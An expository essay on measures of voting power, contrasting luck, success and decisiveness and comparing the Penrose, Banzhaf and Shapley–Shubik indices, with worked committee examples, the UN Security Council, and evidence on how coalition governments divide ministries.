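In 1980 Brian Barry published an essay with the title *Is it Better to be Powerful or Lucky?* The sociologists Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, quote its main definitions. Luck is a person's chance of getting the desired result while making no effort, and decisiveness is how much an effort adds to that chance. Together they make up the probability of getting what one wants, which Barry called success:

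success = luck + decisiveness.

Barry thought that actors have more power if they would be decisive against a wider range of unfavourable preferences, so being decisive in one particular situation is not the same as having power. Lukes and Haglund illustrate the difference between luck and power with Mexico and Costa Rica. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier but not therefore more powerful.

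A voter can always get the result she wants without ever being decisive. In a committee of three that decides by simple majority, two members who belong to the same party and always vote together determine every outcome. If the third member happens to agree with the party about everything, her success is 1, entirely through luck, but her decisiveness is 0 because her vote never changes the outcome. If she disagreed with the party about everything, she would lose every vote and her decisiveness would still be 0.

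Someone who knew only the rule, [2; 1, 1, 1], would calculate her Penrose measure as 1/2 and her success rate as 3/4. Because she always agrees with the party, her success rate is actually 1 and she has no chance of being decisive. Braham gives a similar but more extreme example of a slave whose preferences always match his master's. The slave always gets the outcome he prefers but may have no power.

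### Rules and voting behaviour

Under Penrose's identity, a voter's chance of success rises with the chance of being decisive, yet the third committee member always succeeds and is never decisive. Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*, resolve this by separating the voting rule from the voters' behaviour. They represent behaviour as a list of probabilities, one for each division, and any list that adds up to 1 is allowed. The rule and the list together determine every voter's chance of being decisive and chance of success. If all the probabilities are equal, the chance of being decisive is ψ. In the committee of three, if the party favours half of all proposals, everybody votes yes with probability 1/2, everybody votes no with probability 1/2, and the other six divisions have probability 0.

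On this calculation, the two party members are not decisive either. When all three members agree, any one of them could switch and the other two would still have a majority. The two party members can change the result only by switching together.

Several older measures are special cases of this framework. With equal probabilities, Rae's index of 1969 is the chance of success. Coleman's power to prevent action is the chance that a voter is decisive given that the proposal passes, and Coleman's power to initiate action is the chance that a voter is decisive given that it fails. In the company, A's power to prevent action is 1, because all three divisions that pass need A's vote, while B and C each have a power of 1/3. The power to initiate action is 3/5 for A and 1/5 each for B and C.

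Laruelle, Valenciano Llovera and Martínez Rico proved in *Success versus decisiveness* (2004) that Penrose's identity holds for every rule only if all divisions are equally likely. The pairing argument helps to explain why, because it relies on voters who are not decisive agreeing with the outcome half of the time. That is true of voters who are equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of everyone else. For the identity to hold for everybody, everybody must vote this way, which makes all divisions equally likely. The third committee member does not vote this way, and her success is 1 rather than the 1/2 that the identity would give.

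The special case has led people to underrate the difference between success and decisiveness. In 1979 Pradeep Dubey and Lloyd Shapley described Rae's index as "nothing but the Banzhaf index in disguise", and most later work treated success as secondary to decisiveness. But even when all divisions are equally likely, a voter's chance of success may depend heavily on whether the voter supports or opposes a proposal, while the chance of being decisive does not. The table compares two rules for three voters with one vote each.

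| Rule | ψ | Success overall | Success when voting yes | Success when voting no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two can pass a proposal | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| All three must agree | 1/4 | 5/8 | 1/4 | 1 |

Moving from majority rule to unanimity halves a voter's chance of being decisive and lowers the overall chance of success. But a voter who mostly fears having unwelcome proposals imposed on it may still prefer unanimity, which removes that risk. When Laruelle and her co-authors compared three voting rules that governments were considering for the EU Council, they regarded this risk as an important concern of the member states. They found that success and decisiveness could lead to different conclusions about the rules.

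In Laruelle and Valenciano's framework, success also equals decisiveness plus luck, but they use both words differently from Barry. Their luck is the probability of being on the successful side without being decisive. In the company, with all divisions equally likely, the two versions divide the same success as follows:

| Shareholder | Success | Barry's luck + decisiveness | Laruelle and Valenciano's luck + decisiveness |
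|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/8 | 1/2 + 3/8 | 1/8 + 3/4 |
| B or C | 5/8 | 1/2 + 1/8 | 3/8 + 1/4 |

Barry compares how often a shareholder gets the result it wants when it votes and when it stays out. C gets its result half of the time without voting and 5/8 of the time by voting, so its decisiveness is 1/8. This is half of ψ, as in Penrose's first version of 1946. Laruelle and Valenciano count C as decisive in two of the eight divisions; in three more, it gets the result it wants without being decisive.

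van den Brink and Steffen (2012), in *On the Measurement of Success and Satisfaction*, noticed that Laruelle and Valenciano had mistaken their own notion of luck for Barry's. The difference matters most when people act one after another. Suppose that a proposal goes from a junior official to a manager and then to a director, and that any of them can stop it. If the junior official stops a proposal that the director would also have rejected, the director gets the desired result without doing anything. van den Brink and Steffen say that the director is satisfied but not successful, because success requires an attempt. In an ordinary committee, where everybody votes at once, satisfaction and success coincide.

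They also accuse Barry of inconsistency. If luck is what people get when they do nothing, then none of a dummy's success in a vote is luck, and by Barry's equation a dummy who votes must be decisive. This seems unfair, because Barry defined decisiveness as an increase in the chance of getting what one wants, and a dummy's vote never increases that chance.

### Systematic luck

Dowding applied Barry's distinction to whole societies. He argued that some groups are systematically lucky, because the way a society works regularly brings them what they want without effort. His main example was capitalists. Elections and short time horizons prevent governments from moving to a socialist economy, so capitalists rarely need to intervene in politics to protect their position. Similarly, property developers often get their way in local politics because most residents want growth too. Dowding objected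 to concluding that a group must have used its power to get a policy just because the group benefits from it. He proposed distinguishing powerful people from merely lucky ones by whether they can respond when someone challenges their interests.

Lukes and Haglund think that this stretches the word "luck" too far. A single lottery win is luck, but luck does not explain a result that keeps favouring the same people. In their view, capitalists constrain politicians simply by going about their normal business, because a government's chances of re-election depend on what investors do. They add that the Scandinavian countries, with their social democratic histories, distribute income and welfare differently from other capitalist countries, so how much power capitalists have is partly a political choice. They also deny that power requires deliberate intervention, since not having to act can be a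 sign of power.

Barry did not accept Dowding's extension of his idea either. In *Capitalists rule ok?* (2002), he argued that the reasons people give for denying that owners of capital have power over governments would equally show that voters have none. In *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck* (2003), Dowding defended both his account of power and the usefulness of the concept of systematic luck. Barry replied in *Capitalists Rule. OK?* (2003) that one could deny that capitalists, taken together, have power over governments only by arbitrarily limiting the concept of power.

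Barry's comparison with voters is hard to answer. In the unanimous committee of three, nobody is decisive individually, but the two party members together can change any result. If we tested the members one at a time, we would conclude that none of them had any power, and that voters in a large election had almost none. By the same test, capitalists would be merely lucky whenever no single firm could change a government's policy. *Individually lucky, collectively powerful* (2021), Dowding's later reply to his commentators, discusses how powerlessness depends on how hard it is for groups to act together.

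Dowding's test is still good, provided it covers groups as well as individuals. It is easy to apply to voting, because the voting rule determines what would happen if people's opinions changed. The third committee member would lose every vote if she disagreed with the party, so her success was luck. For capitalists and governments there is no such rule, so people can reasonably disagree about what would happen.

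### Whether to want decisiveness or success

Laruelle and her co-authors argue that success matters more to voters than decisiveness. People usually vote because they want a particular result, and they care little whether their own vote secured it. Barry, whom Braham quotes, made a similar point when he wrote that a committee whose members enjoyed the process but had no interest in the outcome would be frustrating. If the third committee member were certain that she and the party would always agree, she would have little reason to envy anyone with more power.

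She can't be certain, though, and her success depends entirely on opinions she does not control. Decisiveness is therefore the better guide for designing a voting rule, because the designers do not know which issues will come up or who will agree with whom, and a rule that suits a member only while its friends are in the majority gives that member very little. If votes were coin tosses, Luxembourg could have expected to be on the successful side half of the time in 1958, but this would have been a poor answer to a complaint that its vote could never matter. But for predicting how satisfied the members of an existing council will be next year, success calculated with realistic probabilities is much more useful than ψ.

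The two aims are also closer than the debate suggests. Basteck and Lojkine prove that one procedure serves a person at least as well as another, whatever that person and everyone else want, exactly when it always lets the person choose from at least the same outcomes. The theorem requires that people can't gain by misreporting their preferences and that any outcome might be someone's favourite. Both conditions hold for a vote between yes and no.

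In the company, for example, C is a dummy when the quota is 52. Lowering the quota to 51 changes C's situation only when A votes yes and B votes no. The proposal used to fail in that case whatever C did, and now C decides the outcome. C can only gain from this change, whatever the three shareholders want, but B can lose from it, because B no longer has a veto. A new rule can make a voter succeed more often, with no risk of doing worse if other people's opinions change, only if it makes the voter decisive more often.

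## Power as a share of the prize

A voter can bargain with a decisive vote. A shareholder whose support would carry a merger can ask for a seat on the board in return, and a small party can ask for a ministry. The index that Shapley and Shubik proposed in 1954, written φ (phi), is based on this kind of bargaining. It is usually interpreted as the share of a fixed prize that a voter can expect when the winning side divides it. Only the Penrose measure and its rescaled form, the Banzhaf index, are about as popular.

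### Counting orders

To calculate φ, imagine that all the voters support a proposal and declare their support one after another. The pivot is the voter whose support makes the combined votes reach the quota. A voter's φ is the share of all possible orders in which that voter is the pivot. *The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf power indices as probabilities* (Straffin, 1988) quotes a passage in which Shapley and Shubik suggest reading the order as a ranking by enthusiasm, with the keenest members first. The pivot is then the least enthusiastic member whose support the others still need, and so perhaps the one who can drive the hardest bargain.

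The company with the rule [51; 50, 49, 1] has six orders:

| Order | Votes so far | Pivot |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50, 99, 100 | B |
| A, C, B | 50, 51, 100 | C |
| B, A, C | 49, 99, 100 | A |
| B, C, A | 49, 50, 100 | A |
| C, A, B | 1, 51, 100 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 50, 100 | A |

A is the pivot unless it comes first, so φ is 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. These values add up to 1 because every order has exactly one pivot. The Banzhaf index is 3/5 for A and 1/5 each for B and C. Both indices give B and C equal power, but φ gives A slightly more than the Banzhaf index does.

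Listing orders soon becomes impractical, since fifteen voters can line up in more than 1.3 trillion ways. There is a shortcut. Suppose that a losing group of s voters becomes a winning one when a particular voter joins. Of the n! possible orders of n voters, s!(n − s − 1)! put exactly that group first and that voter next. Therefore

φ = sum of s!(n − s − 1)! / n!, taken over all the losing groups that the voter would turn into winning ones.

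A turns three groups into winning ones: B alone, C alone, and B and C together. These contribute 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 to A's φ. B turns only one group into a winning one, A alone, which contributes 1/6 to B's φ. The Penrose measure ψ uses the same groups but weights them equally, here at 1/4 each, while φ gives more weight to groups that are very small or contain nearly everybody else.

Luce and Raiffa complained in 1957 that the random-order account assumes every voter eventually says yes. Kurz and Napel (2018), in *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value*, show that φ does not require this assumption. They have a clerk call the voters in random order. Each answers yes or no, and the pivot is the voter whose answer settles the result either way. If A votes yes and the other two vote no, the pivot is whichever of B and C answers later. Kurz and Napel prove that the chance of being the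 pivot equals φ under every voting rule exactly when the probability of each split into yes and no voters depends only on how many vote yes, not on who they are.

Fair coin tosses satisfy that condition, so φ and ψ can both be derived from the assumption that all divisions are equally likely. Under this assumption, φ is the chance that a voter's answer settles the outcome in a random roll call, while ψ does not depend on the order in which voters are called.

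Few committees vote in random order, and Shapley and Shubik warned that the orders were "just a convenient conceptual device". Felsenthal and Machover (2000) cite this warning in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, and think the only plausible case for φ rests on the general conditions from which Shapley had derived it.

### The conditions behind the index

In 1953 Shapley published a method for estimating what a player can expect from a cooperative game, in which any group of players can make a binding agreement, earn a certain amount together and divide it as they like. A voting rule is such a game if every winning coalition earns a prize of 1 and every other coalition earns nothing. The Shapley value of that game is φ.

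Shapley did not model the bargaining itself, and Felsenthal and Machover think that nobody has a convincing general theory of how three or more players bargain. Instead, he laid down conditions that a reasonable estimate ought to meet and proved that only one formula meets them all. Slightly simplified from Kurz and Napel's version, the conditions are:

- The players' values add up to what all of them can earn together.
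- Players with interchangeable roles have equal values.
- A player who never adds anything to a coalition has a value of zero.
- If we merge two games by adding up what each coalition earns in them, a player's value in the merged game is the sum of that player's values in the two.

These axioms assume more about bargaining than they appear to. Requiring the values to add up to the full amount assumes that the players always reach an agreement and waste nothing. Giving interchangeable players equal values rules out differences in negotiating skill. Additivity means that what players expect from one game does not depend on what else is at stake between them.

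A hard-headed shareholder A might well expect more than two-thirds of the prize by playing B and C off against each other. Braham and Holler's defence of power as an ability protects ψ from this kind of example, but it does not help φ as an expected share, because what people can expect from a negotiation depends heavily on what everybody would sensibly do.

Shapley and Shubik also claimed in 1954 that any other way of assigning power in a committee would lead to a logical inconsistency. According to a footnote in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, it would violate either symmetry (equal values for equal roles) or additivity. Felsenthal and Machover point out that this is false. Shapley's proof covers the whole class of cooperative games and does not carry over to voting rules on their own.

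Additivity places no restriction on a measure that applies only to voting rules, because adding two voting rules never produces another voting rule. For example, A and B must agree under one rule, and A and C must agree under another. If we add the prizes, the three voters together earn 2, but a coalition under a voting rule earns either 1 or nothing. The Banzhaf index is a different, consistent scheme that meets the other three conditions, since its values add up to 1, are equal for B and C, and are zero for dummies.

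Pradeep Dubey repaired the argument in 1975 with a condition that involves only voting rules. We can combine any two rules into an "either" rule, under which a proposal passes if it passes under at least one of them, and a "both" rule, under which it must pass under both. Dubey required a voter's values under the "either" and "both" rules to add up to the same total as the voter's values under the original two.

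This is enough to calculate φ for the company without listing any orders. The company's rule is the "either" rule for "A and B must agree" and "A and C must agree", and the matching "both" rule is unanimity. Two voters who must agree have a value of 1/2 each, and three voters who must agree have 1/3 each. So A's value is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3. B's value is 1/2 + 0 − 1/3 = 1/6, and C's is the same.

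Felsenthal and Machover call Dubey's condition "by no means compelling" for a measure of voting power. They may be right, but the condition gives no reason to prefer ψ to φ, because ψ, the Penrose measure, meets it too. The Penrose measure is 1/2 for each of two voters who must agree and 1/4 for each of three, so the condition requires A's value to be 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4, which it is. The Penrose measure also treats interchangeable voters alike and gives dummies zero, and fails only the requirement that the values add up to 1. Choosing between φ and ψ on these grounds therefore means deciding whether power has a fixed total that the voters share, as a prize does and chances of being decisive do not.

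### Influence or spoils

In 1998 Felsenthal, Machover and William Zwicker named the two ideas. Power as influence, or I-power, is a voter's ability to affect whether proposals pass. Power as prize share, or P-power, is a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winning coalition divides. Felsenthal and Machover say that most of the field had until then treated the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices as rival measures of the same thing.

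The two ideas assume different voting behavior. On the influence view, members want particular policies. They vote on the merits of each proposal, and those who agree end up on the same side. On the prize view, members want to be among the winners, so they bargain beforehand and commit to a coalition. Felsenthal and Machover conclude that P-power makes no sense under a secret ballot, because nobody could check whether the partners had voted as they promised. Decisiveness is meaningful whether the ballot is secret or public. The prize view also has trouble with quotas below half of the votes, because two separate groups can each pass a proposal but can't both take the whole prize.

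Three voters with one vote each show the difference in numbers:

| Rule | φ | ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Any two can pass a proposal | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| All three must agree | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The pivot is the second voter in each order under majority rule and the third under unanimity. Each voter is equally likely to be in either position, so φ is 1/3 in both cases. This is right for equals who share a prize, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to accept majority voting in a council where it has had a veto. That change would double ψ, its chance of being decisive.

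Even for the prize, 1/3 is right only if the voters are sure to win it. If each voted by tossing a coin, they would win the prize half the time under majority rule and one time in eight under unanimity. This difference disappears if we assume that they always reach an agreement.

Coleman thought the prize view misdescribed most voting. He allowed an exception for party conventions that nominate a candidate, because a successful candidate can reward the delegations that supported them. But the consequences of an ordinary bill, he wrote, "cannot be split up among those who constitute the winning coalition". The members are deciding whether to do something, and the result also affects those who voted against it. Coleman therefore counted each set of voters once, regardless of the order in which they might have joined.

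This seems right for a vote on whether to go to war or change the criminal law. But the exceptions matter more than Coleman's example suggests. When a parliament chooses a government, the number of ministries is roughly fixed, and most go to the parties in the winning coalition. Whether the parties receive ministries in line with φ has to be checked against the evidence on coalition governments.

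Members also trade votes across issues. A member who does not care about a bridge may support it in return for help with a school, and members whose votes others often need can collect more favours. This gives the prize view some support even when the bills themselves have no spoils to divide. But the prize is not fixed, since some trades leave nearly everyone better off and others waste money. Nor is it reserved for the winning side, since people whose representatives opposed the bridge can still use it.

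Felsenthal and Machover regard φ as the best candidate for measuring P-power, but they suspect that P-power may have no consistent mathematical form, in which case they would reject φ too. They suspect this partly because Shapley's conditions conflict with another condition that seems equally reasonable. Their doubts are a reason to be cautious about the exact shares, but parties that negotiate over ministries are plainly bargaining over a prize, whether or not a formula can measure their shares perfectly.

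Felsenthal and Machover also describe three less common indices. Deegan and Packel (1978) considered only minimal winning coalitions, which lose if any member leaves. They assumed that these coalitions are equally likely and that members split the prize equally, which gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in the company. Holler (1982) used the same coalitions but treated the prize as a public good, crediting every member with all of it, and then rescaled the totals to add up to 1. This gives the same values for the company. Johnston (1978) divided one point equally among the decisive members of each winning coalition and then rescaled the totals, which gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Felsenthal and Machover reject all three indices. Under the rule [5; 3, 2, 1, 1, 1], for example, Deegan and Packel's index and Holler's both give the voter with two votes less power than a voter with one.

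### A common chance of voting yes

φ can also be derived without a prize. Straffin showed in 1977 that φ is a voter's probability of being decisive if the voters' inclinations rise and fall together. In his model, which Steffen (2002) sets out in *Essays in the Theory of Voting Power*, every voter votes yes with the same probability p. For each proposal, p is drawn at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the voters then vote independently. We can think of p as the quality of the proposal by a standard that all the voters share.

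In the company, B is decisive when A votes yes and C votes no, which has probability p(1 − p). A is decisive unless B and C both vote no, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)². Averaging over all values of p gives

φ for B = ∫₀¹ p(1 − p) dp = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6

φ for A = ∫₀¹ [1 − (1 − p)²] dp = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

C's value is the same as B's. If p is always 1/2, the probabilities of being decisive are 1/4 for B and 3/4 for A, which are their Penrose measures. So ψ describes proposals on which every voter is equally likely to vote either way, while φ averages over proposals ranging from hopeless to very popular.

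With three equal voters under unanimity, a voter is decisive when the other two vote yes, which has probability p². Under majority rule, the voter is decisive when the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). A veto therefore matters most on popular proposals, and a vote under majority rule matters most on divisive ones. Both probabilities average 1/3 over the whole range of p, so on this interpretation it is no longer a defect that φ is the same under both rules. But these averages assume that every value of p is equally likely. In a council that votes mostly on divisive proposals, a voter would be decisive more often under majority rule.

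Felsenthal and Machover accept that φ measures influence when it is derived in this way, but they deny that it is a priori, because they say the voters behave like identical clones. They have a point, since nothing in the rule [51; 50, 49, 1] implies that the shareholders have similar tastes. But "clones" exaggerates what is only a moderate tendency to agree. If A votes yes, the chance that B does so rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the three voters are unanimous on half of all proposals, compared with a quarter if they toss fair coins.

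Steffen replies that nothing in the rule implies independence either. He regards independent votes and a common p as two extremes, and sees no good reason to prefer either if we know nothing about the voters. If we know that the members share a standard, he thinks a measure should take account of it. Steffen is right that independence is an assumption too. His point about shared standards is less persuasive as a defence of a priori power, because a shared standard is a fact about the members and could disappear when new members replace them.

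For Straffin, then, φ and ψ differ only in what they assume about how people vote. Das (2011), in *An Analysis of the Intrinsic Differences Between the Commonly Applied Voting Power Techniques*, objects that they also count different things. In Shapley and Shubik's story, only a voter who turns defeat into success by joining the supporters gets credit, whereas Banzhaf counted any voter who could change the outcome in either direction. This is true of the original story, but in Kurz and Napel's roll call voters can also get credit for voting no, and the result is still φ. Das's distinction matters more when voters can also abstain, because changing an abstention to a yes can have a different effect from changing a yes to a no.

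### The Security Council

The two measures give very different results for the UN Security Council. If every member votes yes or no, a resolution needs nine yes votes, including those of all five permanent members.

An elected member is decisive only if all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members vote yes. This happens in 84 of the 16,384 ways the other fourteen members can vote. A permanent member is decisive if the other four permanent members and at least four elected members vote yes, which happens in 848 ways. Each of the elected member's 84 groups of eight other yes voters adds 8!·6!/15! to its φ, for a total of 4/2145. The permanent members share the φ that remains after the ten elected members' shares.

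| | Each permanent member | Each elected member | Ratio | Ten elected members' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose measure (ψ) | 0.0518 | 0.0051 | 10 | 16.5% |
| Banzhaf index (β) | 0.1669 | 0.0165 | 10 | 16.5% |
| Shapley–Shubik index (φ) | 0.1963 | 0.0019 | 105 | 1.9% |

A permanent member is about ten times as powerful as an elected one by the first two measures and 105 times as powerful by φ. Straffin's model explains the gap. When p is 1/2, a permanent member is decisive about 5 percent of the time and an elected member about 0.5 percent. When p is 0.9, a permanent member is decisive 66 percent of the time, because the others will usually pass the resolution unless it objects. An elected member is then decisive only about once in 28,000 votes, because there are nearly always more yes votes than needed. Such popular proposals are included in φ but not in ψ.

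Which ratio is better depends on its use. The φ figures mean little here as shares of a prize. Shapley named the Council as a body in which "the acquisition of power is the payoff", but Felsenthal and Machover answer that its decisions are public goods, or public evils, that affect everyone. φ has more to recommend it as a measure of influence, because if diplomats seldom bring a resolution to a vote without wide support, the main danger in most votes is a veto.

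Neither ratio describes the real Council, however, because its members can abstain. An elected member who abstains has the same effect as one who votes no. A permanent member who abstains does not add to the nine votes needed, but does not veto the resolution either. Nine elected members could pass a resolution while all five permanent members abstained. This is impossible in the yes-or-no version, where any permanent member who does not vote yes blocks the resolution. Felsenthal and Machover conclude that no yes-or-no rule can represent the Council correctly.

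Allowing for abstention can change the numbers greatly. If all fifteen members act independently and are equally likely to vote yes, vote no or abstain, a permanent member is decisive about 2.3 percent of the time and an elected member about 1.1 percent. A member counts as decisive here if changing its own vote in any way could change the outcome. The ratio between the two is then about two, compared with ten in the usual yes-or-no figures. Assuming equal chances for the three choices is as arbitrary as assuming equal chances of yes and no, and a different assumption would give a different ratio. But part of the permanent members' advantage in the yes-or-no figures comes from counting their abstentions as vetoes.

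## Do rewards follow decisiveness or votes?

If power is a share of a prize, a measure of power should predict how the prize is divided. Coalition governments are the most obvious test, because the partners divide a limited, countable number of ministries. Suppose three parties have 49, 49 and 2 percent of the seats in a parliament, and one of the large parties governs with the small one. All three parties are equally decisive, so if ministries follow decisiveness, the two partners should get half each. If ministries follow seats, the large party should get 49 out of every 51, or 96 percent.

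In real governments, rewards follow seats much more closely than decisiveness. In 1961 the sociologist William Gamson proposed that each member of a coalition would expect rewards in proportion to what it contributed. Eric Browne and Mark Franklin tested this on European governments in 1973 and found an almost perfect correlation between a party's share of the ministries and its share of the coalition's seats. Political scientists now call this pattern Gamson's law. Some ministries matter more than others, but when Paul Warwick and James Druckman weighted them by importance in 2006, the shares were still roughly proportional to seats.

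The law is only approximate. Martin and Vanberg (2026), in *Refining Gamson*, examined 910 parties in 308 governments from 16 parliamentary democracies. The usual straight-line fit to these data predicts that a party gets 6.8 percent of the ministries plus 0.79 times its share of the coalition's seats. Small parties therefore get somewhat more than their share and large ones somewhat less. But the formula can't be right for every government, because the predicted shares total 92.6 percent in any two-party coalition and 106 percent in any four-party coalition.

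Martin and Vanberg avoid this problem by working with ratios. They estimate that, in general, the ratio of ministries is the ratio of seats raised to the power 0.71. In a two-party coalition, a party with four times as many seats as its partner therefore gets about 2.7 times as many ministries, or 73 percent of them instead of 80. An exponent of 1 would be Gamson's law, and an exponent of 0 would mean equal shares regardless of seats. The exponent also varies between governments, which the older method had missed. If it follows a bell curve, as their model assumes, it ranges from about 0.46 to 0.97 in the middle 95 percent of cases.

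### Seats or voting weights

Even if rewards closely match seats, they may still follow decisiveness, because parties with more seats usually have more power too. In *Voting Weights and Formateur Advantages in the Formation of Coalition Governments*, Ansolabehere, Snyder and colleagues (2003) tried to separate the effects of seats and power. They studied coalition governments from 14 countries between 1946 and 2001 and replaced each party's seats with a voting weight, using the smallest whole numbers that give the same winning coalitions. For example, four parties with 6, 5, 5 and 1 seats have weights of 1, 1, 1 and 0. Some real parties with as much as a tenth of the seats had a weight of 0.

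These weights differ from φ and the Banzhaf index. Under the rule [3; 2, 1, 1, 1], the largest party has 40 percent of the weight, but both indices give it 50 percent of the power. The case for using weights comes from bargaining theory. A party with a weight of 2 brings a coalition as many votes as two parties with a weight of 1, so it cannot demand a larger reward than those two would demand together. In the model in *Legislative Bargaining under Weighted Voting* (Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere, 2005), this competition makes a party's expected reward proportional to its weight, except when there are many heavy parties.

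The theory builds on a model that David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989. One party, chosen at random, proposes how to divide the prize, and the others vote on it. If the proposal fails, a proposer is again chosen at random. Three parties with equal power and an equal chance of being chosen can each expect a third of the prize by waiting. The proposer therefore offers one of the others a third, offers the remaining party nothing, and keeps two-thirds. In studies of governments, the proposer is called the formateur, the party that puts the coalition together.

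If partners shared the ministries in proportion to their weights, with no bonus for the formateur, each extra percentage point of weight would bring a party about two percentage points more of the ministries, because a bare majority coalition holds only about half of the total weight. The Baron–Ferejohn model predicts one point, plus a bonus of about 45 points for the formateur. Ansolabehere and colleagues estimated 1.12 points and a bonus of 15 points, or about two ministries in an average government of 15. The gain per point of weight was close to the model's prediction, but the bonus was only a third of the predicted size. Every party in government also got about one ministry that its weight did not explain, perhaps because ministries can't be split or because partners think it unfair to leave anyone with nothing.

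In the 36 simplest cases in the data, only three parties had any weight, and their weights were equal. The formateur received 63 percent of the ministries on average. Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that this fits the Baron–Ferejohn prediction of 67 percent and rules out an equal split. It does rule out an equal split, but Gamson's law could produce the same average. In these parliaments the three parties had, on average, 44, 39 and 12 percent of the seats, and the largest usually formed the government. Dividing ministries in proportion to seats, as Gamson's law predicts, would give the largest party 53 percent of them if it governed with the second party and 79 percent if it governed with the third.

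In *Bargaining in n-party legislatures over government formation*, Laver, de Marchi and Mutlu plotted the individual three-party cases from the same data. If the Baron–Ferejohn model were right, formateurs' shares would cluster at two-thirds and their partners' at one-third, however many seats each held. Instead, the shares rose steadily with seats, as Gamson's law predicts. The model also implies that coalitions contain no unnecessary members, but only 143 of the 329 governments in the data met that condition.

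Laver and colleagues found a more basic problem in how formateurs were identified. Of the 250 parties recorded as formateurs, 249 went on to hold the premiership. The only exception was in Italy in 1993, when a nonparty technocrat led the government. Warwick, who supplied the data, confirmed that he had normally identified the formateur by who became prime minister. A party that counts as the formateur because it won the top job must have at least one ministry, so some of the bonus results from the way formateurs were identified. Laver and colleagues tried to identify them instead from news reports written before each government took office, but found it impossible. After the German election of 2005, for instance, Angela Merkel and Gerhard Schröder both insisted for weeks on becoming chancellor.

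They then repeated the analysis with and without the prime minister's post, and with and without seats as an explanatory variable. The bonus is in percentage points, and the last two columns show how many percentage points a party's share of ministries rises for each extra point of voting weight or of seats in parliament.

| Ministries counted | Seats included? | Formateur's bonus | Per point of weight | Per point of seats |
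|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | no | 15 | 1.12 | – |
| All | yes | 7 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| All except prime minister | no | 8 | 1.20 | – |
| All except prime minister | yes | 0 | 0.27 | 1.02 |

Once seats are included, voting weight adds so little that its effect could be due to chance. The formateur's bonus shrinks to 7 points, or one ministry in a government of 15, and disappears if the prime minister's post is left out. Laver and colleagues conclude that being the formateur brings no real advantage. This goes a little too far, because the post of prime minister is part of the reward and, according to a survey of party leaders by Laver and Ben Hunt, by far the most valuable part. But the table is strong evidence that, apart from the post of prime minister, ministries follow seats and not voting weights.

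Warwick and Druckman also found that parties with more bargaining power than their size would suggest were more likely to get more than their proportional share. Decisiveness might therefore explain some of the departures from Gamson's law, even though seats explain most of the pattern.

### What a party can expect

None of this directly tests φ, which estimates what a party can expect before anyone knows which coalition will form. That expectation includes the chance of being left out of government, whereas Gamson's law covers only the parties that get in. A proper test would average a party's ministries over many governments, counting zero when it was in opposition.

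The three-party cases allow a rough version of this test. All three parties are equally decisive, with a φ of one-third, so in the long run each should get about a third of the ministries. But the largest party formed 26 of the 36 governments, the second largest about a quarter, and the smallest only one. If the largest parties kept the average 63 percent of ministries when they formed a government, they got about 45 percent of all the ministries in the sample that way, not counting any they held as junior partners. On this evidence, φ underestimates what large parties get.

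Large parties probably do well at this stage for reasons outside the voting rule. Heads of state often ask the leader of the largest party to try to form a government first, and voters may expect this. Parties also care about policy, so they may refuse to form a coalition even if it would have enough votes to win.

### Why ministries might follow seats

Dividing ministries in proportion to seats is an obvious standard of fairness, and it saves the partners from arguing about every post. The parties could also have agreed to it before the election. Royce Carroll and Gary Cox argued in 2007 that parties planning to govern together have a reason to promise each other ministries in proportion to the seats they win, because each will then campaign harder. Party leaders might also confuse seats with power, although experienced negotiators seem unlikely to keep making that mistake.

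Another possibility is that ministries do follow decisiveness, but that the real voters are individual members rather than parties. Suppose that, in a parliament of 100, a party with 40 seats governs with a party that has 11. The coalition has just the 51 votes it needs, so any one of its members could end its majority. If the members all bargained separately and equally, each would get 1/51 of the ministries, and the parties would get 40/51 and 11/51, as Gamson's law predicts. Real members do not bargain one by one, but factions within parties do make threats, and a leader with 40 members to satisfy needs more posts than a leader with 11. The standard calculation leaves out this pressure because it treats each party as a bloc.

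Counting ministries may also miss part of what a party gains. A small party that gets only one ministry may have won a change in the tax law as well, and nobody has a reliable way to add the two together. So the evidence counts against using φ to predict ministries, but it does not show that small decisive parties gain little from their position.

A proportional division of ministries has even less bearing on power as influence. In the parliament of 49, 49 and 2 percent, the small party can defeat a government bill by voting with the opposition, however few ministries it holds. The Penrose measure describes this ability, so the division of ministries is no evidence against the measure.

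### Bargaining in the laboratory

Experimenters can separate votes from decisiveness much more cleanly because they can assign votes at random, decide who makes proposals, and pay the whole prize in money. In Frechette, Kagel and Morelli (2003), *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, groups of three divided $30 by majority vote, with 108 people in the first round of sessions. In some groups each person had 33 votes. In others two people had 45 each and the third had 9. Any two people could pass a proposal in either case, so everyone had equal power. Everyone submitted a proposal, the computer picked one at random, and the group voted on it. If it failed, they started again.

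Gamson's law predicts that someone with 45 votes will team up with the person who has 9 and take 45/54 of the $30, or $25. The Baron–Ferejohn model predicts $20 for the proposer and $10 for one partner, however the votes are distributed. The Baron–Ferejohn model fitted the differences between the groups better than Gamson's law did. But proposers kept much less than $20. Even when the rules strongly favoured the proposer, partners would not accept shares they considered too small, although the model predicts that they would.

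Frechette and colleagues then made the chance of being the proposer proportional to votes, so people with 45 votes were five times as likely to propose as the person with 9. The model predicts that everyone should still earn $10 on average, because the large voters will choose the small one as their partner about 90 percent of the time. The small voter would seldom earn the proposer's $20 but would often earn the partner's $10. In a further variation, the prize halved after each failed proposal. The model predicted that this would raise the proposer's share to $25, but the share rose by much less.

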